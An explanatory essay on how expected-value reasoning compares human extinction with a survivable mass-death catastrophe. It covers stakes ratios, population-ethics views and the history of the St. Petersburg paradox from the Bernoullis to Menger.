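# Weighing human extinction against mass death: expected value and the St. Petersburg paradox

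## How does expected value compare two catastrophes?

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. People who study disasters can use it to rank risks that differ in both size and likelihood. The method is most contentious when it is used to compare human extinction, in which all humans die and there are no later generations, with a mass-death catastrophe, which kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who can recover. Extinction is presumably less probable, but some writers hold that it would be so much worse that a very small chance of it outweighs a far larger chance of losing billions of lives.

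Others take that conclusion as a sign that the method has failed. They can point to the St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle that Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713. It is a gamble on coin tosses in which every prize is finite but the expected payoff is infinite. The dispute belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and also to ethics, because someone has to judge how bad each outcome is.

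### The basic terms

An outcome is one way a choice may turn out, and its probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely it is. A lottery ticket with a 1-in-100 chance of paying 500 dollars has two outcomes, 500 dollars (probability 0.01) and nothing (probability 0.99). Its expected value is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 0, or 5 dollars. A single ticket never pays 5 dollars, but this average is useful for comparing tickets with different prizes and odds.

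The odds of winning a lottery are known, but human extinction has never happened, so its probability can't be based on how often it occurs. The probability has to mean something else, such as how confident a well-informed person should be that extinction will occur. Expected value is calculated the same way with either kind of probability, though the result is only as reliable as the probabilities used.

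Utility is the number that a decision theory assigns to an outcome, and it need not be proportional to money or lives. In Daniel Bernoulli's classic example from 1738, a ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Buying it makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Expected utility is the same weighted sum as before, with utilities in place of ducats.

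Expected utility depends on how far apart the utilities are, as well as on their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely and wonders whether to carry an umbrella. If staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Similarly, almost everyone would rank extinction as worse than the death of half of humanity, but that ranking alone is not enough to decide which of the two to spend money on preventing. The decision also requires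 the stakes ratio, which is how many times worse extinction is than the smaller catastrophe.

Value is bounded if it has a limit, as an exam mark out of 100 does, and unbounded if a larger value is always possible, as with a count of lives. Unbounded value differs from infinite value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats them as separate challenges to expected utility. In Pascal's Wager, a single outcome, eternal life with God, has infinite value, whereas in the St. Petersburg game every outcome has a finite value but there is no largest one.

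A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of outcomes falls so slowly as they get larger that the extreme ones dominate the average or make it infinite. Suppose that a disaster with 1,000 deaths has a probability of 1 in 100, that one with 10,000 deaths is five times rarer, and that one with 100,000 deaths is five times rarer again. They contribute 10, 20 and 40 expected deaths, so the rarest disaster accounts for more than half of the total.

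### Programme M and Programme E

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme M removes a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 4 billion people, after which humanity would recover. Programme E removes a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction, which would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

| | Programme M | Programme E |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe removed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
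| Present deaths if it happens | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Expected present deaths averted | 40 million | 80,000 |
| Expected lives saved if extinction also costs 10^17 future lives | 40 million | 10^12 (a trillion) |

If we count only present deaths, M does 500 times as much good as E, because extinction kills twice as many people but is a thousand times less likely.

Under either programme, by far the likeliest result is that the money makes no difference to anyone, so one might object that these expected deaths are fictions. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, considers this objection in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He grants that an experiment with a tiny chance of destroying the Earth will most probably kill nobody, but he still calculates the expected deaths, which come to 120 for a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people. He argues that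 rational people are normally averse to risk and that society treats the loss of N lives as at least N times as bad as the loss of one. If both premises are right, the gamble is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. But a reader who thinks each further death adds a little less to the badness of a disaster will reject the second premise, and could then find that the expected death toll overstates the harm.

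The last row of the table depends on one further assumption. Kent estimates that losing all future generations would mean losing roughly 10^17 lives, if some ten billion people at a time, each living about a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. Adding the 8 billion people alive today would barely change that total. Multiplying it by 1 in 100,000 gives an expected 10^12 lives saved for E, 25,000 times the figure for M.

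So the ranking turns on the stakes ratio, and it is easy to work out where it flips. Let M remove a probability p of a loss of size D, and let E remove a probability q of a loss of size X. M averts an expected loss of p × D and E averts q × X. E is therefore the better choice when

q × X > p × D, or equivalently X / D > p / q.

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the stakes ratio, and the right-hand side is the ratio of the probabilities, p / q, which is 0.01 divided by 0.00001, or 1,000. E is preferable when extinction is more than 1,000 times as bad as M's catastrophe, or worse than the loss of 4 × 10^12 (4 trillion) lives. The stakes ratio is 2 if we count only present deaths and about 25 million if we include 10^17 future lives.

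The gap between those two numbers is so wide that even modest concern for the future is enough to reach the threshold. At Kent's rate of about 100 million lives a year, humanity would have to last only some 40,000 years, rather than a billion, for extinction to mean the loss of 4 trillion lives. Even if we keep the figure of 10^17 lives but discount future ones, E still matches M when a future life counts for only one 25,000th of a present one. Someone who gives future lives no weight at all still has a ratio of 2 and chooses M, however many future lives there could be.

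The example slightly favors E, because it assumes that M's catastrophe does not reduce the size of later generations. If the population instead stayed at half of Kent's ten billion for 1,000 years, about 50 billion fewer people would be born. The break-even point would then rise from 4 trillion lives to about 54 trillion, still far below 10^17.

The rule also gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk at which E beats M. If extinction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, E beats M if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 2.5 billion. Because the future at stake is so large, an analyst who had overestimated E's effect by a factor of 10,000 would still be right to recommend it. That ought to make people uneasy, because in most practical work a mistake of that size in a probability would ruin the recommendation.

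### Why choose by the average at all?

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that the option with the higher expected value is the better choice. The older defence of this assumption relies on repetition. According to the law of large numbers, if someone takes the same gamble many times and the results are independent, the average gain per gamble will very probably be close to the expected value. A lottery that sells 100,000 of the tickets described earlier, each with its own independent draw, will pay out close to 5 dollars a ticket, so it can set its prices accordingly.

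The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains several objections to this argument, and they are especially strong for extinction. People choose a career or a spouse once or a few times, and it is unclear why the average over an imaginary series of choices should govern a single one. Real trials also often affect one another. For example, a failed course of antibiotics makes the next more likely to fail. Even in a long series of independent trials, a result near the average is highly probable but not certain.

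One can at least imagine repeating M many times. A world that ran 1,000 such programmes, against 1,000 unrelated dangers, would expect about ten of them to avert a catastrophe, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 in 10,000. Extinction can't be averaged over a series in this way, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to take further gambles or benefit from the average. A large and varied collection of gambles also averages out, but only if no single gamble is far larger than the rest. Pooling E with the other, quite different risks that governments take therefore doesn't solve the problem, because E has 10^17 lives at stake and nothing else in the pool is big enough to offset it.

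Perhaps partly for such reasons, most of the weight now rests on a different argument, which needs no repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, and they laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
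- Transitivity: if the person likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then the person likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of a chance of A and a chance of C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided that whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

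They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when the outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Anyone who refuses to rank lotteries this way must therefore reject at least one of the conditions.

Funding M leaves a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction, and funding E leaves a 1% chance of mass death. A 1-in-100,000 chance is the same as a 1% chance of a 1-in-1,000 chance. The 1% is common to both options, so by Independence it makes no difference to their ranking. The choice is then between the certain death of 4 billion people and a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies and no one comes after. Anyone who would fund E must choose the certain deaths over the 1-in-1,000 chance, or violate Independence. E may look much less attractive in this comparison than it did in the table.

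Some people will want to answer the two questions differently, and Maurice Allais's paradox is a well-known precedent. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many people choose a certain 2,400 dollars over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so the switch violates the Independence axiom. People still disagree about whether to revise the preferences or reject the axiom.

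Continuity also has critics. It implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for even a slight reward if its probability is small enough. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for 10 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these same people would cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar note, and so accept a minute chance that a car will kill them. This is a good reply for individual lives. For extinction, Continuity rules out the view that we should never accept even a tiny chance of it to prevent a lesser disaster. Someone who holds that view has no finite stakes ratio, so the break-even rule does not apply to their choices.

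Accepting all four axioms is not enough to justify the table. The axioms support maximising expected utility, but they do not require utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives, so counting expected lives takes a further premise. They also do not fix the stakes ratio. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as the death of 4 billion people will fund M, and someone who thinks it is 25 million times as bad will fund E, but neither has to violate an axiom.

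## How much worse is extinction than the death of most people?

The philosopher Derek Parfit posed the best-known version of this question near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

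Parfit's reason was that human history may have much longer to run. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so nearly all of human history could still follow a war that killed 99% of people. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, reads Parfit as caring most about one part of that history, progress in ethics, which Parfit thought religion had held back. Coghlan finds this too narrow and adds science, art and the variety of human cultures.

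If the badness of extinction is X and that of the smaller catastrophe is D, the first step down is D and the second is X − D. Parfit is therefore right that the second step is bigger as long as extinction is more than twice as bad as the smaller catastrophe. Choosing Programme E over Programme M required a ratio of more than 1,000, so someone who puts the ratio at 10 would agree with Parfit about the steps and still fund M.

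But if only deaths mattered, Parfit would be wrong by a wide margin. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing the remaining 1% adds 80 million, so extinction kills only about 1.01 times as many people. X has to include something other than present deaths.

### Counting people who would never be born

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) had already estimated how much worse extinction would be in *Foreign Affairs*. New calculations suggested that a nuclear war could darken and chill the planet enough to threaten everyone, while people had previously thought several hundred million deaths was a reasonable upper limit. Some commentators said the difference was only one order of magnitude. Sagan objected that they were counting only the people the war would kill. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years and another ten million years of humanity, roughly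 the span of a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes of about 5 billion people each, or 500 trillion people. By this count, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills 500 million.

Sagan's factor of a million depends on which smaller war he compared with extinction. Dividing his 500 trillion by the 4 billion deaths in Programme M's catastrophe gives a ratio of 125,000. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote a larger estimate that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2013. His conservative figure is at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, the total if a billion people were alive at any given time for a billion years. That gives a ratio of 2.5 million, compared with 25 million from Kent's 10^17, and Bostrom's less conservative estimates are higher than his 10^16.

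These counts differ by a factor of 200, but all are far above the threshold of 1,000. They assume that humanity lasts the full period, and a continuing yearly risk of extinction would make the expected future much shorter.

Turning a count of lives into a ratio also requires the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. The total view favours survival only if future lives are good on balance. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) collects reasons to doubt that they are. In his last years, Parfit himself asked whether the good in future history would outweigh the bad, and said only that our descendants might make the future very good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people. Others point to the suffering humans cause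 animals, which also counts.

If there would be 10^17 future lives, and the average one were worse than nothing by just one ten-millionth of the value of a present life, their total value would be minus 10 billion present lives. That would outweigh the loss from the 8 billion deaths, so on the total view extinction would be the better outcome. Uncertainty about whether the future will be good or bad has a much smaller effect. With a 60% chance that future lives are as good as today's and a 40% chance that they are as bad as today's are good, the expected value is still a fifth of the original figure, which gives a ratio of 5 million. To bring the ratio down to Programme M's level, a pessimist has to think that the good and bad futures almost exactly balance, or that the bad ones outweigh the good.

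The total view also has awkward consequences for decisions about having children. If the well-being of possible people counts in full, a couple who could have a happy child have much the same kind of reason to do so as to save a child's life, which few people believe. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint.

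### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People whom extinction would prevent from being born therefore don't count, and the ratio is 2 again, as it was for present deaths alone. It may be slightly lower, because M's catastrophe leaves 4 billion survivors to grieve and live with the destruction, while extinction leaves no survivors to suffer.

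Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a related position from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that no one could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it would keep many people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would bring pain or death to living people, and it would traumatise them. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), who disagree with her in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, say this view rests on the claim that nobody can have an interest in coming into existence. Her conclusion is about wrongdoing rather than the size of a loss, and contractualists are usually reluctant to add up different people's complaints, so she need not accept the ratio of 2 either.

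An extinction that kills no one is a harder case for these views. In *The fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell described a substance that sterilises everyone on Earth but does no other harm. People live out their normal lives, and the population slowly falls to zero. On a strict person-affecting view, the only bad effect is the sadness of those who live through it, so this extinction would be far less bad than M's catastrophe. Many readers will think this conclusion is mistaken.

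It is less clear what the badness of extinction shows. Some philosophers take it as evidence that creating happy lives is valuable. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which prioritizes preventing suffering, objects that extinction also involves other things, such as frustrating what living people want. Schell's case is open to this objection, since most people want to have children or at least want there to be some. To avoid it, one would have to imagine a last generation that was entirely content to be the last, and intuitions about such people are probably weak evidence.

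The strict person-affecting view has a worse problem with misery. It implies that the suffering of a child whose life would be nothing but agony gives nobody a reason not to create the child, because the child will exist only if someone creates it. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, calls a similar implication of David Heyd's theory "impossible to believe". Most people who like the person-affecting idea therefore count the misery of possible people but not their happiness, a combination philosophers call the Asymmetry.

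### Is it a loss if a good life never begins?

McMahan rejects the Asymmetry. He argues that if a possible child's misery is a reason against creating it, then a possible child's happiness should be some reason in favour. He thinks a good life is good for the person who has it, but he doesn't claim that existing is better for the child than never existing, because if the child never exists there is no one for whom that could be worse. In his view, the reason to give someone a good life by creating them is real but weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who already exists.

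That puts the stakes ratio between the two extremes, and its size depends on how weak the weaker reason is. On Kent's count, E would match M even if a future life counted for only one 25,000th as much as a present one. The required weight is about one 2,500th on Bostrom's count of 10^16 lives and about one 125th on Sagan's count. These weights are small enough that someone might hold McMahan's view, feel no duty to have children, and still fund E.

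*Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) quotes McMahan's own worry that if the reason to create well-off people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe, but if it is strong, we have a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept. McMahan also thinks that the reason not to create a miserable life is much stronger than the reason to create a happy one, so adding up very many weak reasons to create happy lives may not solve this problem. Suppose that one future life in 100 is as bad as each of the other 99 is good, and that bad lives count in full. Good lives then need a weight of more than 1/99 for the future to count as a gain, and a weight of 1/25,000 is far too small.

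Roberts's main objection is to McMahan's explanation of why extinction is bad, which starts from a case of Jonathan Glover's. Everyone alive takes a pill that gives them the best possible life but makes them infertile. McMahan thinks this would make things worse even though nobody who exists has lost anything, so he concludes that the explanation must mention the people who could have had good lives and now won't. Roberts accepts that merely possible people matter for their own sake, that their moral status doesn't depend on whether they actually exist, and that a good life benefits the person who has it. She denies that these premises lead to his conclusion, because he also needs to show that when someone misses out on a good life by never existing, this loss counts against the outcome in which they never exist.

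She proposes instead that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the world where it suffers, but the happy child doesn't exist in the world where it misses out, so its loss does not count against that world. This answers McMahan's argument from misery to happiness by identifying a difference between the two cases that is at least plausibly relevant. It also suggests a reason to distrust adding up weak reasons. Roberts asks whether someone who lets a two-year-old's well-being collapse could make up for it by having twenty more children, and thinks not.

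In a second argument, McMahan supposes that we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people, nearly all of whom would have good lives while a few would have terrible ones. If happiness can't count in favour of creating people, populating the planet seems wrong because a few would be miserable. Roberts replies that each possible settler would very probably have a good life, and that we may take this gamble for them just as a parent may accept a small risk for a child in the hope of a large benefit. She concludes that the choice is permissible, but grants that the resulting world, with its few miserable people, is worse than the world in which none of the settlers ever lives.

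That is a large concession, because humanity's future will also contain some terrible lives. By the same reasoning, survival would seem to be a worse outcome than a painless extinction, even if we are free to aim for survival. Roberts has shown that McMahan's explanation is missing a step, but she claims only that her thesis is credible. A reader who finds this ranking of outcomes absurd has a reason to reject that thesis. In any case, she counts the losses of people who exist, so her ratio for an extinction that kills 8 billion people would start from about 2.

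### Is humanity worth keeping for its own sake?

Someone can think extinction is uniquely bad without caring how many people ever live. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons to prevent extinction, one based on having more happy lives and the other on humanity's "final value", or value for its own sake. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains that Frick compares humanity's final value to that of natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Valuing such things properly includes wanting them to last. Other writers argue that earlier generations made sacrifices that will have been worthwhile only if there are later people to benefit.

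Scheffler (2012), in his lectures *The Afterlife*, starts with what extinction would mean to people now living. He asks how you would feel if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Some projects would lose their point at once, such as research on a cure for cancer that will take a century. In a variant taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more children are born. He predicts widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures). According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), he explains this by arguing that valuing something involves wanting it to continue.

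The despair Scheffler describes harms living people, so even someone with a person-affecting view can count it, but it won't raise the ratio much. If news of the coming extinction removed all the value from the remaining lives of 8 billion people, that would be about as bad as killing them, and if they then died in the catastrophe, the loss of those years shouldn't be counted again. A sudden extinction that nobody foresees would cause no despair.

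The value of humanity itself could raise the ratio further, but Fanciullo notes that these views leave open how much value it adds. If future well-being is not counted, E beats M only if humanity is worth nearly 4 trillion lives on top of the value of the people now in it, or about 500 times the value of everyone alive. That figure, like any other specific figure, seems hard to defend.

Fanciullo objects to any such extra value. He imagines a long future in which every life is just barely not worth living. He thinks extinction would be better than that, and expects Frick and Scheffler to agree. He then imagines improving the lives one at a time until each is barely worth living, at which point survival is clearly better. If well-being is all that matters, survival becomes better once the good in the lives, taken together, outweighs the bad. If humanity has value of its own, survival should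 become better earlier, while the lives taken together are still bad, which means that humanity's value makes up for people's misery. Fanciullo finds that implausible, and thinks the only way to avoid it is an arbitrary rule about when the extra value applies.

If the extra value is small, a defender can probably accept this, since it isn't obviously mad to keep science and music going even if the total balance of well-being is slightly negative. But an extra value of 4 trillion lives would justify continuing humanity even if that balance were negative by the equivalent of nearly 4 trillion lives. So the objection is strongest when the extra value is large enough to make E preferable.

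### What if the survivors don't recover?

Humanity was guaranteed to recover from Programme M's catastrophe. Real disasters carry no such guarantee, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks extinction is millions of times worse than the death of most people. If r is the probability that a collapse ends in extinction, the expected harm of the collapse is (1 − r) × D + r × X, or roughly D + rX when r is small.

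If r is 1 in 1,000 and X is 10^17 lives, the collapse has an expected loss of about 10^14 lives, 25,000 times the 4 billion immediate deaths. Removing a 1% chance of this collapse, as M does, lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the same reduction as E. M also saves an expected 40 million present lives. At this value of r, M is at least as good as E whether future lives number a trillion or 10^50, provided that survival is worth having at all. If r is 1 in 10,000 and X is unchanged, E is about ten times as good as M.

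For anyone with a very high stakes ratio, the choice depends on r. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan quoted a group of 40 biologists who met in April 1983 to assess the new climate findings. They doubted that anyone could survive for long amid the cold, radiation and ruined farms after a large nuclear war, and concluded that the extinction of the species "cannot be excluded". The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a war after which temperatures stay too low for farming for about a decade and most people starve, but it acknowledges that extinction is debatable and that there is no way to know without fighting the war.

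Luke Oman, a climate scientist, co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter that included a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot. He put the chance that nobody would survive that scenario at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He expected people in places such as New Zealand to get by on fishing and poorer harvests. He also cited our ancestors' survival of the Toba eruption about 70,000 years ago, which may have had similar effects on the climate. He said that he had never made such an estimate before and could be well off.

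If his range is right, E is between ten and a hundred times better than M on Kent's count. But a figure as low as 1 in 10,000 is only as reliable as the model behind it. If there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 10%, that alone adds 1 in 1,000 to the overall risk, which is enough to remove E's advantage.

Oman's estimate also leaves out a future in which people survive but never rebuild. If the population stayed at a tenth of Kent's ten billion for the next billion years, 9 × 10^16 fewer people would live, 90% of the loss from extinction on the total view. A person-affecting view would count almost none of that loss. For Frick, the loss would depend on how the survivors lived, since he wants humanity to flourish and not merely to persist. So the higher someone's stakes ratio, the more they have to worry about wars and pandemics that leave survivors.

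### What people say when asked

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about most people's opinions in experiments with 2,507 participants in total. They replaced his 99% with 80% to make recovery believable, as Schubert (2018) explained in a talk about the work. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted anyone who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

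Each participant answered one of several versions of the question. One was about zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and a fourth described that future as a utopia. The table gives the percentage of those asked who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
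|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit correctly predicted how most people would answer the plain question. Schubert and colleagues infer that most people focus on the immediate victims and think little about the long term unless prompted. The results for zebras and for the reminder held up in both countries, but the effect of sterilisation was not statistically significant in the US sample. The far-right column comes from only 71 people, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups, so it mainly confirms that people who work on extinction risk answer as expected.

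The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, about a sixth of the British participants who saw the plain question and a third of the students. These exclusions probably don't explain the pattern. Even if every excluded British participant had chosen the first difference, the figures would be 19% for the plain question, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the utopia.

The wording is a bigger worry. The utopian version described a future without war, crime or depression, said that humanity would definitely recover from the 80% catastrophe, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Schubert called this a very strong manipulation and was not sure that a milder one would persuade as many people. It also makes the answers hard to interpret, because participants might have been moved by the happy lives, as on the total view, or by the lost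 culture, as Frick would be. The plain version didn't mention recovery, so someone who doubted that the surviving 20% could rebuild had good reason to find the first difference greater, even if they cared a great deal about the long-term future.

The researchers also did not ask how much greater the difference was. Counting only deaths, extinction is 1.25 times as bad as losing 80% of humanity. The question only separates people who think extinction is more than twice as bad from those who think it is less than twice as bad. A participant who thought it three times as bad is counted as finding extinction uniquely bad, as is one who thought it a million times as bad, though only the second would choose Programme E over Programme M.

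## What does the St. Petersburg game show?

Someone who chooses Programme E lets a 1-in-100,000 chance outweigh a 1-in-100 chance because so much more is at stake. The St. Petersburg game takes this reasoning to its limit. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and 2^n on toss n.

For the first heads to come on toss n, the coin must land tails n − 1 times and then heads, which has a probability of 1/2^n. The expected value in dollars is therefore

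(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so it adds exactly one dollar to the expected value. Since there is no limit on the number of tosses, the expected value is infinite. If a gamble is worth its expected value, a ticket for this one is worth buying at any finite price.

Yet half of all players win 2 dollars, and three quarters win 4 dollars or less. Someone who paid a million dollars would get the money back only if the first 19 tosses came up tails, a 1-in-524,288 chance. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that few of us would pay even 25 dollars, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* (1998) reports that many commentators agree with him. At that price, a player makes a profit one time in 16.

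### From the Bernoullis to Menger

Nicolas Bernoulli posed the original puzzle, which used a die, in a 1713 letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. One person rolls until a 6 comes up, then pays the other an amount that depends on the number of rolls. If the payment is one coin per roll, the expected payment is 6 coins. If it doubles with each roll, the expected payment is infinite, because the chance of getting that far falls by only a sixth each time. Nicolas promised Montmort "something most curious", but Montmort answered that such problems had no difficulty. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he never did the calculation.

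Gabriel Cramer, a young mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. His prizes were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half those in the modern game, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected value. He wrote that no person of good sense would give 20 ducats to play. His explanation was that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it.

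Cramer turned this into numbers in two ways. He first supposed that money beyond 2^24 ducats, about 17 million, would give him no more pleasure. The first 25 tosses then contribute half a ducat each, all later tosses together contribute another half, and the total is 13 ducats. His other suggestion was that the utility of a prize is its square root, so that 40 million ducats give only twice the pleasure of 10 million. The expected utility is then

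1/2 × √1 + 1/4 × √2 + 1/8 × √4 + 1/16 × √8 + … = 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.18 + … ≈ 1.71.

Each term is about 0.71 times the one before, so the sum converges, to about 1.71. A sure payment of 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 ducats, has the same utility, so the ticket is worth that much to Cramer's player.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, reached a similar idea independently and published it in 1738 in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, which gave the game its name. Daniel assumed that utility is the logarithm of a person's total wealth, so doubling that wealth always adds the same amount of utility. For a player who owns nothing else, Cramer's version of the game is as good as a sure 2 ducats. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) gives Daniel's figures for richer players as about 3 ducats for someone with 10, about 4 for someone with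 100, and about 6 for someone with 1,000. By the same formula, the game is worth 20 ducats only to someone who already has roughly 300 billion.

Nicolas told Daniel in 1732 that the theory was ingenious but "does not solve the knot of the problem", because he wanted a price that was fair to both players, however much pleasure either took in money. He suggested counting very small probabilities as zero instead.

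Nicolas's complaint matters more when the prizes are lives. Extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot, because they have fewer good uses left for it. But the ten-thousandth person saved in a rescue has as much to lose as the first. Someone may still think that each further life adds a little less value to an outcome, but they need a different reason from Daniel's.

Even for money, these repairs work only for the particular prizes in Cramer's game, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. If a player's utility is the square root of the prize, as Cramer proposed, the bank can pay 4^n dollars instead of 2^n. The square root of 4^n is 2^n, so each toss again adds one unit to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite. If the utility is the logarithm (to base 10) of the prize, the bank can pay 10^(2^n) dollars, which is 100 dollars if the first heads comes on the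 first toss, 10,000 on the second and 100 million on the third. The utilities are then 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the expected utility is again infinite.

If a player's utility function has no upper limit, then for every n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n for that player. A bank can create a St. Petersburg game for the player by offering those prizes. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, but this solution has problems of its own.

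Modern writers state the prizes as 2^n units of utility rather than as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these prizes could be days in heaven, or hours in Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that produces any experience its user wants. On the total view, they could also be happy lives, provided each additional life counts as much as the one before.

### Worth more than anything it can pay

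Some features of the game look suspicious but are harmless. The coin could in principle land tails forever, but this has probability zero, and the player would win nothing. Most players win less than the average, but the same is true of ordinary lotteries.

In any gamble with a largest prize, such as an ordinary lottery, the best result is at least as good as the average, but in the St. Petersburg game every possible prize is below the average. A player who goes by expected value would therefore rather have an unplayed ticket than any sum it could pay. The philosopher James Joyce calls this absurd for people who gamble only to increase their fortune.

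Suppose you and a friend have each played a separate St. Petersburg game, and your winnings are in two sealed envelopes. Whatever you find in yours will be a finite sum, but your friend's unopened envelope has infinite expected value, so by that measure you should be willing to pay a dollar to swap. You know this before you open anything, so it seems you may as well pay the dollar now. But the two envelopes are equally good at this point, so you would be paying a dollar for nothing. This can't happen in a game with a largest prize, because there is at least one result you would want to keep.

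The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the paradox as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The amount of utility it is rational to pay for the game is higher than every finite amount.
2. The buyer knows that the amount they actually receive will be finite.
3. It is not rational to knowingly pay more for something than one will receive.

The second claim is hard to deny, and most writers reject the first. The third is less of a problem than it seems, since someone who pays a million dollars doesn't know they will win less, but only thinks it extremely likely. The three claims conflict only if the buyer pays more than any finite amount, which nobody can do.

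Alan Hájek and Harris Nover are among the few who defend the first claim. They consider versions of the game that stop early. If the bank ends the game and pays nothing when heads hasn't come up by toss 10, the expected value is 10 dollars. If it waits until toss 11, the expected value is 11 dollars, and so on. The full game never pays less than any of these shorter games and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth at least as much as each of them, and therefore more than any finite sum.

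This is a good argument for anyone who accepts expected value in games of limited length, and it shows that the discomfort arises even in finite games. A game that stops after 1,000 tosses has a largest prize, and its expected value is 1,000 dollars. A player who paid that much would lose money 511 times out of 512. Anyone who thinks that price is absurd already disagrees with expected value, or with the assumption that utility is proportional to dollars.

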